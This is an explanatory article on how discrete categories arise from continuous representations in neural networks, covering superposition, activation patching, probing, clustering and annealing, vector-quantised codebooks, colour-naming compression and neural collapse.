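# How discrete categories arise from continuous learned representations in AI systems

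## What does it mean for a continuous representation to contain categories?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through long chains of simple arithmetic. The numbers it computes along the way can vary almost smoothly, with a great many possible values between any two settings. But the answers people get from it fall into distinct kinds, such as that the picture shows a cat, the patch is green, or the next word is "Paris". Somewhere between the arithmetic and the answer, a continuum has turned into categories. A category in this sense is a group of states that something treats as the same, so what counts as a category depends largely on what that something is.

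Part of the disagreement is philosophical. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) argues that continuous physical processes do not by themselves have a finite set of discrete states, so an experiencing agent, whom he calls the mapmaker, has to supply one. The opposing view is that a system's dynamics and training can divide its states, and that these divisions affect what the system does next whether or not anyone interprets them.

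### From text to numbers and back

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes a new list and passes it on. The list a layer computes for one input is called an activation. A list of 1,000 numbers is also a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, so researchers describe activations in geometric terms. Two activations can lie close together, a thousand can form a clump or a curve, and a surface can divide the space into non-overlapping parts, which together form a partition. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers it multiplies by, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. The arrangement of the activations results from this process, and no one specifies in advance what the points should mean.

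Language models start from text, which a tokeniser first cuts into pieces. The tokeniser has a fixed list of character strings, typically tens of thousands of them or more, and every piece of text becomes a sequence of entries from that list, the tokens. A short common word is usually one token; a rare word may take several. The model looks up a starting vector for each token. In a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, that vector then becomes a running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer's work, leaving out a rescaling step, as

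new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output.

Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, works on each position separately. At any depth, the residual stream equals the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. The token "bank" starts with the same vector in a sentence about rivers and in one about loans, and the layers' additions make the two vectors different.

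After the last layer, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Attention uses the same function to set how much each position contributes. In both places, the softmax gives every option a weight above zero instead of selecting one.

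### Features, and how they share space

A single number in an activation seldom has one clear meaning, so researchers look for features, which are properties of the input that a network represents. They often model features as directions in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) cites the earlier finding that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". In this view, an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

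Researchers have not settled what should count as a feature. Elhage and colleagues consider three answers: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a single neuron. They tentatively prefer the third. Barez and colleagues require a structure that predicts the presence of a concept and changes the model's behaviour when altered. Defining a feature as a property people can understand makes it depend on human vocabulary, so it is harder to tell whether a category belongs to the network or to the people describing it.

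A feature is not automatically a category either. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, treat a feature as a set of possible values with distances between them. If values and activations correspond one to one and continuously, a feature with seven separate values gives seven separate points, a feature that varies over an interval gives a curve, and a circular feature gives a loop. Embeddings of colour names from an OpenAI text-embedding model fell roughly around a loop in the order of the colour wheel. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, representations of the years of the twentieth century lay along a bent curve in nearly perfect order (a rank correlation of 0.97 on the stricter of two measures). "Green" and "the 1950s" are familiar categories, but a reader has to decide where they begin on such a loop or curve.

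A representation can also contain more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into a plane, which has only two perpendicular directions, and then recover them. When most features were present most of the time, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, they represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 per cent they represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Superposition works because features that rarely occur together rarely interfere. It scales well because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension of the space.

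Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, analyse the smallest case, in which two features, each either 0 or 1, are represented by a single number h, the first minus the second. A decoder that reads positive h as the first feature and negative h as the second is wrong only when both are present, because h is then 0, just as it is when neither is present. If each feature is present 5 per cent of the time, independently, this decoder accounts for about 95 per cent of the variation in each. The best linear decoder never accounts for more than half, however rare the features are. How much a representation appears to contain therefore depends on the decoder, and a poor score from a simple decoder is weak evidence that a feature is absent.

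### Changing a state, and leaving it alone

Researchers use activation patching to test whether part of a model's activations affects its output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a simple version. Researchers run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrite one activation with the saved one, and compare the scores for "Paris" and "Rome". If the score for "Paris" rises relative to the score for "Rome", the overwritten activation carries something that distinguishes the two landmarks. The test doesn't show whether the activation also carries features that the prompts share, such as being in English or asking for a place, because the swap doesn't change them.

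A component may still matter even if patching it leaves the output unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of an AND circuit, where a later component responds only when two earlier ones both carry the right signal. In a run where neither does, patching the right signal into just one of them changes nothing, though both are needed. Patching the wrong signal into either one in a run that works does change the output, which reveals that component's role. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, is therefore too quick to take an unchanged output to mean that the relevant information is elsewhere.

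An attractor is a state, or set of states, towards which nearby states move as a system evolves without an intervention such as patching. One example is a system that repeatedly replaces a number x with tanh(2x), where tanh is a smooth S-shaped function running from −1 to 1. Starting from 0.1, x becomes 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and eventually settles near 0.96. The rule is smooth, yet every positive starting value settles there and every negative one settles near −0.96. Lerchner accepts that machines can settle in this way, giving the example of a transistor holding at 5 volts, but denies that this amounts to having symbols.

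### Three claims under one phrase

The claim that a network's representation "contains" a category, such as *past tense* or *cat*, can mean three things. The first is that an investigator, using a tool chosen beforehand, can draw a boundary that separates, for example, the activations for past-tense verbs from those for present-tense verbs. The second is that the activations themselves form clusters, dense groups with sparse space between them. The third is that the rest of the network uses the distinction, so that moving an activation across the boundary changes the output a good deal, while moving it within one side barely changes the output.

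An example on a line separates the claim about use from the other two. Let the activation be a single number x, let inputs spread it evenly between −1 and 1, and put the boundary at 0. The rest of the network is one sigmoid readout, which gives the probability of answering "yes":

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−gx)).

This is what a softmax over two options becomes when their scores differ by gx. The constant g is the gain.

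| x | p with gain 1 | p with gain 50 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.475 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.993 |
| 0.3 | 0.574 | almost 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | almost 1 |

When the readout has gain 1, moving the activation from −0.1 to 0.1 raises the probability by 0.050, and an equal step from 0.3 to 0.5 raises it by 0.048. Crossing the boundary at 0 therefore has hardly more effect than moving the same distance on one side of it. With gain 50, the first step raises the probability by 0.987 and the second by less than a millionth. The activations are the same in both cases. They form no clusters, and a reader can divide them at 0 whatever the gain. In this example, whether the network treats the two sides as two kinds depends on the readout.

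Even the steep readout changes continuously. It gives 0.73 at x = 0.02, and it rises from 0.01 to 0.99 between about x = −0.09 and x = 0.09. A readout's use of a category is therefore a matter of degree, and how steep a slope must be to count as a boundary is debatable. It also depends on which output is measured. For example, two shades of red may be interchangeable for naming a fruit but far apart for matching a paint. Researchers use the term "stable region" for a set of internal states of a language model within which small changes barely alter its output.

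The other claims don't imply one another either. A reader can divide the curve of years at 1950 even though the activations have no gap there. Clusters may have no effect on the output, for example if English and French sentences form two tight groups but every later weight that would pick up the difference is zero. A network can also use a boundary that has no cluster on either side. For example, activations could fill a disc evenly while later layers answer "yes" near the centre and "no" further out. No straight cut can separate those two regions, and none can separate a dense ball from a ring around it, even though the ball and ring are two clusters.

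These last cases do depend on limiting which boundaries the reader's tool can draw. Without that limit, a reader could always trace the gap between two clusters, or copy the rest of the network and use its answers. Researchers usually impose such a limit because a flexible enough tool may be doing the sorting itself. *Probing Classifiers (2021)*, a review of the most common kind of tool, repeats an earlier warning that a complex probe may find features that the network never uses.

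A category can be readable from a model's activations even when the model did not need it for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense so that tense could not help with the task. They then froze the models and trained a probe, a small separate classifier, to tell past from present in the activations for new sentences. The probe was right 78 to 83 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. For models trained on the same amount of text in mixed tenses, it was right 80 to 83 per cent of the time. Much of the tense information came from word vectors already trained on other text, since probes on models that started from random word vectors scored only 60 to 63 per cent. These results don't show whether altering the tense signal would change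 the models' judgements, which would take an intervention such as patching to test.

### Discreteness by design

Some parts of a language model are discrete by design. For example, the model can only receive tokens from a fixed list. But the boundaries between tokens need not match boundaries between the model's later states. "Big" and "large" are different tokens that may produce similar states in the residual stream, while the single token "bank" can produce two states that are far apart, depending on the context.

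The output is also discrete, because a program has to pick one token from the probabilities. If it always picks the likelier token, then in the example on the line it answers "no" at −0.1 and "yes" at 0.1 even with gain 1, where the probabilities of "yes" are 0.475 and 0.525. The picking rule causes this switch at 0. If the program instead picks at random according to the probabilities, the two inputs give nearly the same mixture of answers. The chosen token joins the text and affects everything that follows, but the discrete choice is not evidence that the states before it fell into two groups.

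Computers also store numbers with finite precision, so an activation can take only finitely many values. Shi and colleagues calculate that if each of m numbers lies between −R and R and distinguishable values are at least δ apart, there are at most (1 + 2R/δ)^m combinations. Ten numbers between −1 and 1 in steps of 0.01 already allow about 10^23, and the vectors in language models have hundreds or thousands of numbers. These combinations form a very fine grid, but the grid does not group its points into categories. On the line, rounding to steps of 0.01 leaves −0.1 and 0.1 twenty steps apart, the same distance as 0.3 and 0.5, whereas the steep readout separates the first pair and merges the second.

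## How can compression turn a continuum into a finite set of categories?

Rounding activations to a grid much coarser than a computer's number format discards differences between them. If only "low" or "high" is recorded, for example, many different numbers share each label. Any compression this severe produces a finite set of categories. Methods differ in who or what sets the number of categories and the boundaries between them.

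### Bins that an analyst chooses

The simplest method is binning, which divides the range of a measurement into intervals. Suppose eight patients have readings of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 10 and 21 on a blood test, and an analyst wants two bins. Equal-width binning cuts the range at its midpoint, 11, and puts seven patients in one bin and one in the other. Equal-frequency binning puts four patients in each bin, so it cuts between 4 and 5.

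Entropy-based binning also needs a label for each patient. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. With two possible labels, it is 0 when everyone in a group has the same label and 1 when the labels are equally common. If a doctor has diagnosed the patients with the three lowest readings as healthy and the other five as ill, the entropy of the whole group is 0.95 bits. The average entropy within the bins is 0.86 bits after the equal-width cut, 0.41 after the equal-frequency cut, and 0 after a cut between 3 and 4, so the entropy-based method selects the last of these.

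The analyst sets the number of bins, either directly or by choosing a rule for when to stop dividing. The boundary depends on the analyst's rule and the readings, and in the entropy-based case also on the doctor's diagnoses. Lerchner's account fits this kind of category well, because the same eight readings can be divided in all three ways and someone outside the data picks one.

### Clustering as a trade between detail and information

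In clustering, the boundaries depend more on the data. In k-means, the most common method, the analyst chooses the number of centres, k, and a program places them among the data. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. Each repetition either lowers the distortion (the average squared distance between a point and its centre) or leaves it unchanged.

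The result of k-means can depend heavily on where the centres start. In *Deterministic Annealing for Clustering, Compression, Classification, Regression, and Related Optimization Problems*, Rose (1998) drew data from six overlapping clouds and ran a method of this type 25 times from random starts. The best run reached a distortion of 6.4, but 80 per cent of the runs got stuck at 12.5. The boundaries between categories may therefore partly reflect where the centres happened to start.

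Rose's alternative, deterministic annealing, starts with soft assignments and hardens them gradually. A point x belongs to centre yⱼ with probability

p(j | x) = exp(−|x − yⱼ|² / T) / Σₖ exp(−|x − yₖ|² / T).

The assignment probabilities are a softmax over negative squared distances to the centres, and the temperature T controls how sharply they favour the nearest centre. The formula comes from minimising the distortion minus T times the entropy of the assignments, so raising T spreads each point's assignment more evenly across the centres, while lowering it puts more weight on reducing distortion. The algorithm starts with a high T, at which every centre sits at the mean of the data, and lowers it slowly. Rose proved that a group of coinciding centres can first split when T falls to twice the largest variance of the group's data in any direction, and that it splits along that direction.

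The smallest example has half the data at +1 and half at −1, with two centres at y and −y. A point at +1 belongs to the centre at y with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−4y/T)), and a point at −1 belongs to it with probability 1 − p. The mean of the data, weighted by these probabilities, is 2p − 1, which equals tanh(2y/T). The centres therefore stop moving when

y = tanh(2y/T).

The variance of the data is 1, so the split comes at T = 2. Above that temperature, the equation has only the solution y = 0. Below it, there are two more solutions, one positive and one negative.

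| T | centres | chance of belonging to the nearer centre | distortion | information in the assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | both at 0 | 0.50 (a tie) | 1.00 | 0 bits |
| 1.9 | ±0.38 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.11 bits |
| 1 | ±0.96 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.85 bits |
| 0.5 | almost ±1 | almost 1 | 0.001 | almost 1 bit |

At T = 1 the resting points are the same as in the earlier example of an attractor. Here they are attractors of the fitting procedure, and the data points do not move.

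The table also shows the trade-off between bits and distortion that links the method to compression. The rate-distortion function gives the smallest number of bits that achieves a given distortion, and Rose shows that annealing amounts to computing it. The temperature T sets how much distortion one more bit must remove to justify adding it. In this example, the user chooses the temperature at which to stop but doesn't specify that there should be two categories.

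The sharpness of the boundary also depends on which kind of entropy the designer uses to measure indecision, even when the data and temperature stay the same. *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments* (Felix Arredondo, Ucan Puc and Astengo Nouguez, 2026) shows that soft assignments of Rose's kind become those of k-means only as the temperature approaches zero. With a different entropy, the assignments can become exactly hard while the temperature is still positive. In the example above, the paper's condition allows centres at exactly +1 and −1, with no points shared between them, at any T up to 2.

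### Splits without clusters

Data at two separate points form two clusters, but a centre can also split when the data have no clusters, because the condition for a split depends only on variance. Numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1 have a variance of 1/3, so a single centre splits at T = 2/3. As T approaches zero, the two centres settle at −0.5 and 0.5, with a boundary at 0, where the data have no gap. Dividing the interval reduces the distortion from 1/3 to 1/12, so the two categories are useful for compression even though they aren't evidence of two clusters.

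A better test is to add more centres and see how much the distortion falls. For the data at +1 and −1, the second centre removes all the distortion, so a third cannot reduce it further. For the evenly spread data, n centres leave a distortion of 1/(3n²), which falls smoothly as n grows, so no value of n stands out. Rose gives an example in between, with six round clouds of equal variance. As the temperature fell, the number of distinct centres increased one at a time to six, and by the last stage shown it had jumped to 19, which Rose calls an "explosion". The jump happens because a round cloud has no longest direction along which to split. In data like these, the jump provides a reason to stop at six that is based on the data.

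Even when a division is useful, its position may be arbitrary. Suppose the data lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. The variance is 1/2 in every direction, so the first split comes at T = 1 and could go in any direction. At zero temperature, each of the two centres represents half the circle and lies about 0.64 from the middle, giving a distortion of 0.59. Rotating both centres by the same angle doesn't change the distortion. In practice, the boundary's position depends on the small random nudge that a program uses to separate coinciding centres.

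The loop of colour names that Modell and colleagues found resembles this case. Compression alone could divide the loop into arcs, but it could favour particular boundaries only if some parts were denser or if errors were penalised more heavily in some parts than in others.

### Codebooks inside a network

K-means divides fixed data, but when vector quantisation is used inside a network, training can also move the activations being divided. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced the best-known version, the VQ-VAE. It is an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and then reproduce it. An encoder turns the input into a vector z, the program replaces z with the nearest vector e in a codebook, and a decoder tries to rebuild the input from e.

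The replacement step makes the encoder hard to train. Training uses gradients, which measure how a small change in each number would change the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. A small change in z usually leaves the nearest code the same, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere and the encoder can't learn from it. Van den Oord and colleagues therefore compute the gradient at e and copy it to z as if the replacement had not happened, a method called the straight-through gradient. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes this estimate as biased but effective.

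The loss has three terms:

loss = reconstruction error + |sg(z) − e|² + β |z − sg(e)|².

The symbol sg ("stop gradient") means that what is inside the brackets is treated as a constant. The reconstruction error trains the decoder and, through the copied gradient, the encoder. The middle term moves the code towards the encoder's output, much as k-means moves a centre towards its points. The last term, the commitment loss, moves the encoder's output towards the code. Van den Oord and colleagues set β at 0.25.

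A VQ-VAE with two codes, −1 and 1, replaces an encoder output of 0.3 with the nearest code, 1, and passes that to the decoder. The middle term of the loss pulls that code down towards 0.3, while the commitment loss pulls the output up towards 1. If a lower number would improve the decoder's output, the copied gradient pushes the encoder output down, and once it passes the midpoint between the codes, the decoder receives the other code. The boundary and the activations both shift until training settles, so a VQ-VAE can create clusters that the activations did not have at the start.

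The designers set the maximum number of categories by choosing the size of the codebook. The boundaries are learned in training, and each must lie halfway between two codes. The decoder receives the same vector for every encoder output with the same code, so it treats those outputs alike, more strictly than the steep readout in the earlier example did. This happens whether or not anyone interprets the codes, although people built the step that enforces it.

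Compression need not reduce performance much. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, van den Oord and colleagues' model used 4.67 bits per dimension to describe an image, against 4.51 for an autoencoder with a continuous middle stage. A model trained on raw speech without transcripts, with 512 codes and a sequence of codes 64 times shorter than the waveform, kept the words of a recording but changed the intonation. Training it to reconstruct speech with few codes was apparently enough to favour distinctions that carry words over finer details of the sound.

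Van den Oord and colleagues also tried to train from scratch with a soft mixture of codes that would harden over time. No quantisation took place, because the decoder learned to recover the continuous vector from the mixing weights. A list of codes therefore does not make a representation discrete if the network can still pass on the exact proportions of the mixture.

### Codes that fall out of use

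Models often use fewer categories than their codebooks contain. Each data point moves only its nearest code, so a code that starts far from the data may never move. *Beyond Stationarity* (2026) connects this problem, called codebook collapse, with changes in the encoder's outputs during training, because codes that receive no updates do not move with them. One remedy in the paper passes the whole codebook through a learned transformation, so that updating one code also shifts the others. Felix Arredondo and colleagues report that soft assignments also keep codes in use, because they give every code a share of every point.

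Another solution is to fix the codes in advance instead of learning them. Finite scalar quantisation reduces the encoder's output to a few numbers and rounds each to one of a few fixed levels. For example, one number with eight levels and three numbers with five levels give 8 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 1,000 combinations. The designers set both the number of categories and the boundaries between grid cells, much as an analyst does with equal-width bins. The encoder still learns which inputs to send to which cell, so training determines the boundaries between inputs.

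A bottleneck can hide differences that the rest of a system could use. *The Compression Gap* (2026) varied the codebook size of a robot-control model that used finite scalar quantisation. With 1,000 codes, the model scored 53.8 per cent with a weaker image encoder and 57.4 per cent with a richer one. The richer encoder kept its advantage with 1,920 codes, although scores did not change steadily with codebook size. A larger codebook doesn't guarantee that more information gets through. *dNaViT* (2026) notes that the codebook for its image codes determines which codes are available, not how much information is retained.

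### Codebooks in language models

*Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) tested whether a language model could still work with such a bottleneck. The researchers took trained transformers, inserted codebooks after the attention heads or MLPs, and continued training. Each codebook replaces the activation with the sum of the k codes closest to it in direction. Only the individual contributions to the residual stream come from a finite list, because the stream still sums them across many layers.

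Their clearest experiment used an artificial language with a known set of categories. A simple machine generated sequences by moving among 100 states, each with ten possible next states, and a small transformer learned to continue them. In a version with one active code at each codebook, some codes came to represent particular states. They detected those states with an average precision of 97 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for the best single neurons. The codes also affected the model's predictions. Replacing the codes for one state with those for another in the MLP layers made the model predict almost as if the machine were in the other state.

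However, the model in this experiment produced valid moves only 64 per cent of the time when restricted to single codes, against 97 per cent for the original. With 128 active codes at each codebook the figure rose to 96 per cent, but each codebook's output was then a sum of 128 codes rather than a single category. When only the attention heads had codebooks, one active code was enough to reach 96 per cent. In a language model with 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), using eight codes per attention head lowered next-token prediction accuracy from 50.5 to 46.7 per cent, about the level of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters.

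Tamkin and colleagues also tried fitting codebooks without changing the model's weights, and performance was much worse. This suggests that the original activations were not already close to a small set of codes, and that the extra training moved them there. The researchers chose the number of codes and how many could be active, and training the altered model determined the boundaries. The codes are better evidence about what a transformer can learn to do than about categories in the original model.

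The largest recent model with a learned codebook uses the codebook for prediction, rather than to read or restrict existing states. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that averages the internal states of four consecutive tokens into a "concept" vector, and a separate module that predicts the next such vector. The vector is divided into segments, and the codebook has 64 codes for each segment. In the smallest GPT-2 version, the vector has 12 segments, which allows 64¹² combinations, or nearly 5 × 10²¹. This set is finite, but it is far too large for each combination to be a familiar kind of category.

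The Intern-NCP Team's *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) applies the method to a model with 8.9 billion parameters, trained on 5.73 trillion tokens of text. The model matched the final training loss of OLMo-3-7B, the model on which it builds, after 51 per cent of the tokens. After full training, it scored 2.45 points higher than OLMo-3-7B on average across benchmarks and 5.99 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Part of that advantage could come from its greater size. It came close to the training loss of an ordinary model with the same number of parameters while using 85 per cent of the computation.

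These gains don't show that the model works in discrete concepts. The predictor outputs a weighted mixture of codes rather than a single code, and its target is the continuous average of the next group's states. A stop-gradient prevents the loss that fits the codebook from pulling the token states towards the codes. The codebook limits the possible predictions, but they can still vary smoothly between codes, as in the soft mixtures that caused van den Oord and colleagues' attempt at quantisation to fail.

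Liu and colleagues' comparisons give another reason for caution, because most of the improvement seems to come from working with groups of tokens. The comparisons included ContextLM, which also works with groups of tokens but has no explicit step for predicting concepts. At 124 million parameters, average perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 101.9 for the ordinary model, 87.2 for ContextLM and 84.8 for the codebook model. At 1.5 billion, the figures were 29.7, 25.9 and 26.4, so the codebook model did slightly worse than ContextLM.

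Other researchers fit a codebook to a model's activations without changing the model. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, compared such a codebook with k-means and with hierarchical clustering, which builds groups by merging the most similar ones. They removed the direction of a token's assigned group from the model's last-layer activation and measured the change in the model's confidence. For RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned here to sort news articles, the results were nearly the same, at 0.726 for the codebook, 0.718 for k-means and 0.722 for hierarchical clustering. For Llama-2 on toxic comments, the codebook did better, with 0.123 against 0.050 for k-means and 0.080 for hierarchical clustering. The news result shows that different ways of grouping the same activations can do about equally well on a test of influence.

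*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method from the same group, which links a codebook at one layer to the activations at a higher one. On film reviews with RoBERTa, removing the method's concept directions cut a probe's accuracy by 93 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for clustering. On the same reviews with Llama-2, the drop was 13 per cent for the codebook and 14 per cent for clustering. On news articles with BERT, a model similar to RoBERTa, the drop was 13 per cent for the codebook and 64 per cent for a sparse autoencoder, which uses combinations of learned directions.

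For codebooks of this kind, the researchers choose the number of groups, and the fitting procedure sets the boundaries between groups. The model's activations constrain where those boundaries go, but the model itself never uses the codebook. Sparse autoencoders raise a similar problem because researchers also choose the size of the dictionary.

### Why colour words divide a continuum

Human languages also compress a continuum when they name colours. People can distinguish a very large number of colours but use only a few common words for them in everyday speech. Languages differ in how many colour words they have and where the boundaries lie, but the differences are far from random. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Efficient Compression in Color Naming and Its Evolution* that each language strikes a near-optimal balance between a simple vocabulary and an accurate one.

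Their account uses the information bottleneck, a relative of rate-distortion theory. A speaker has a particular colour in mind, M, which is slightly uncertain because perception is, and chooses a word, W. A listener uses the word to work out the colour, U. The best naming system minimises

I(M; W) − β I(W; U),

where I measures how many bits one quantity carries about another. The first term is the complexity of the vocabulary, and the second is its accuracy. Four equally common words with sharp boundaries have a complexity of 2 bits. Fuzzy boundaries lower that number, because knowing the colour then no longer settles the word.

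The constant β plays the role of 1/T in annealing. A word can't carry more information about the colour than about the speaker's representation of it, so accuracy never exceeds complexity. When β is 1 or less, the best system therefore has a single word for all colours. As β increases, categories split one after another, as Rose's clusters do when the temperature falls. The probability of using a word also falls exponentially, as it does for assignment to Rose's clusters, but with the information lost when the word stands in for the colour rather than with squared distance.

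Zaslavsky and colleagues compared the optimal systems with naming data from English and from the 110 languages of non-industrial societies in the World Color Survey. The real systems came close to the theoretical limit, and small changes in β accounted for much of the variation among languages. Like real languages, the optimal systems had soft boundaries and regions without a consistent name. These findings support compression as an explanation for the structure of colour vocabularies, but they don't by themselves show how those vocabularies developed historically.

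The boundaries in this account are less arbitrary than those on an even ring because some divisions of colour space can be more efficient than others. Perceptual colour space is irregular, with the most vivid yellows being light and the most vivid blues dark, for instance. People may also need to talk about some colours more often than others. Within the theory, β determines the number of categories, while the shape of colour space and how often people need to refer to each colour determine the boundaries. Researchers estimated these quantities long after speakers had begun using the words.

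Experiments with communicating networks can test whether the same pressure works without human speakers. *Communicating Artificial Neural Networks Develop Efficient Color-Naming Systems* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021) describes pairs of networks trained on a guessing game. One network received a colour and sent a symbol, and the other had to use the symbol to tell that colour from a different one. The researchers supplied the colours, the available symbols and the reward for a correct guess, but did not assign meanings to the symbols.

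The networks developed naming systems whose balance of complexity and accuracy closely matched that of human languages. Games that demanded finer discrimination led to more complex systems. When the researchers allowed continuous messages instead of separate symbols, the systems became more complex and eventually less efficient, so the discrete channel partly caused the human-like balance. The researchers set the maximum number of categories and how finely the networks had to discriminate, while training determined how many symbols the networks used and which colours shared one.

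In *Trading off Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity in Emergent Communication*, Tucker, Levy and colleagues (2022) train networks that choose messages from a learned codebook, as a VQ-VAE does. The loss balances success at the task, how well a message conveys the input and the complexity of the messages, each with its own weight. In colour games, the resulting systems were again similar to human ones, and the networks could adapt their vocabularies as communicative needs changed. The weights determine how much an extra distinction must improve task success or informativeness to outweigh the complexity it adds, so the people who set them control the number of colour terms only indirectly.

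## Why does training gather examples into separate clusters?

Late in training, an ordinary image classifier's activations for all the training images of one class usually shrink towards a single point, and the points for different classes spread out evenly. Researchers call this neural collapse. A VQ-VAE has a codebook that pushes its activations into groups, but an ordinary classifier has no such part. Its training only rewards a high probability for the correct label, and activations scattered loosely on the right side of each boundary would be enough to get every label right.

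### The four properties of a collapsed classifier

A classifier's earlier layers turn an image into a last-layer activation vector h. Each of the K classes has a weight vector w and a constant b, and its score is w·h + b, where w·h is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two vectors. The network outputs the class with the highest score. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described four changes, numbered NC1 to NC4, that occur together when training continues after a network has stopped making errors on its training images.

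NC1 is the shrinking of each class to its mean. To measure it, Papyan and colleagues divide the variance within classes by the variance between class means, sum over all directions, and divide by the number of classes, K. For two classes on a line, with means at −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 within each, the measure is 0.25 / 1 / 2 = 0.125. If the standard deviation falls to 0.1, the measure falls to 0.005. Doubling every activation leaves it unchanged, so it measures how tight the clusters are relative to the distances between them.

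NC2 concerns the positions of the class means. Measured from their overall mean, they come to have equal lengths and equal angles between them. The size of the angle follows from the fact that vectors measured from their own mean add up to zero. If each has length 1 and every pair has the same cosine c, the squared length of their sum is K + K(K − 1)c. Setting this to zero gives

c = −1/(K − 1).

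With three classes, the cosine between any two class means is −1/2, an angle of 120 degrees, so the means form an equilateral triangle. With ten classes the cosine is −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees, and with a thousand the angle is barely more than 90 degrees. The squared length of the vectors' sum can't be negative, so K vectors of equal length can't have an average pairwise cosine below −1/(K − 1). The class means are therefore as far apart in direction as they can all be at once. Papyan and colleagues track how much the means' lengths vary and how far the cosines are from −1/(K − 1).

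Under NC3, each class's weight vector lines up with that class's mean. Papyan and colleagues measure this by rescaling both sets of vectors to the same overall size and calculating the distance between them. Under NC4, the network comes to choose the class whose mean is nearest to the activation. They measure this by counting how often the network's answer for a test image differs from the class with the nearest mean. They also prove that NC3 and NC4 follow from NC1 and NC2 if the final step is the linear classifier that either minimizes squared error on the activations or maximizes the margin between classes.

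A fully collapsed classifier therefore divides its last-layer activation space as a codebook of K class means would. The activations form clusters (NC1 and NC2), and the final step uses those clusters by assigning each activation to the class with the nearest mean (NC4).

### What the 2020 experiments found

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks, using three well-known designs (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and seven image collections that ranged from the handwritten digits of MNIST to the photographs of ImageNet. Within each collection, every class had the same number of images. For each of the 21 pairings of design and collection, they tried 10 or 25 learning rates, which set the size of the training steps, and analysed the network with the best final test score. Each network trained for 300 or 350 epochs, or passes through the data.

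During training, the variation within classes shrank relative to the distances between class means. The class means became more equal in length and in the angles between them, and the gap between the classifier's weights and the class means narrowed. The networks' predictions also disagreed less often with the rule of choosing the class with the nearest mean. All of these trends continued after the networks classified practically every training image correctly.

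Further training usually improved accuracy on new images too. Between the first epoch without training errors and the final epoch, test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 pairings, and the median change was a gain of 0.35 percentage points. On ImageNet, however, it fell from 65.4 to 64.5 per cent for the ResNet and from 65.0 to 62.4 per cent for the DenseNet. Tight clusters of training images therefore do not guarantee that a network will classify new images more accurately. NC1 also does not prevent the activation for a new image from landing between clusters.

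### Why the loss favours this arrangement

Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss. For one image, the loss is −ln p, where p is the softmax probability of the correct class. It is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. Because the loss never reaches zero, training keeps changing the network even after the network makes no errors.

Theorists study these changes with the unconstrained-features model, which leaves out the images and all the earlier layers. It assumes that a large enough network can give each training image almost any last-layer activation, so it treats each activation as a list of numbers that training can set freely. In the version used here, activations have a fixed length as vectors, and training penalises large weights in the network's final step.

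A simple example has three classes in a plane. Every activation has length 1, the three weight vectors have length 2 and point at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and b is zero. An image of the first class whose activation also points at 0 degrees gets scores of 2, −1 and −1. The model gives the correct class a probability of 0.91, so the loss is 0.095.

If half of the first class's activations instead point 30 degrees to one side and half point 30 degrees to the other, each image in the class gets scores of 1.73, 0 and −1.73, and its loss rises to 0.189. Moving both halves back to the middle lowers the loss, so training pushes the activations towards NC1. Kothapalli's 2022 review of the theory, *Neural Collapse*, gives the general result that replacing each of a network's outputs for a class with their average never raises the cross-entropy.

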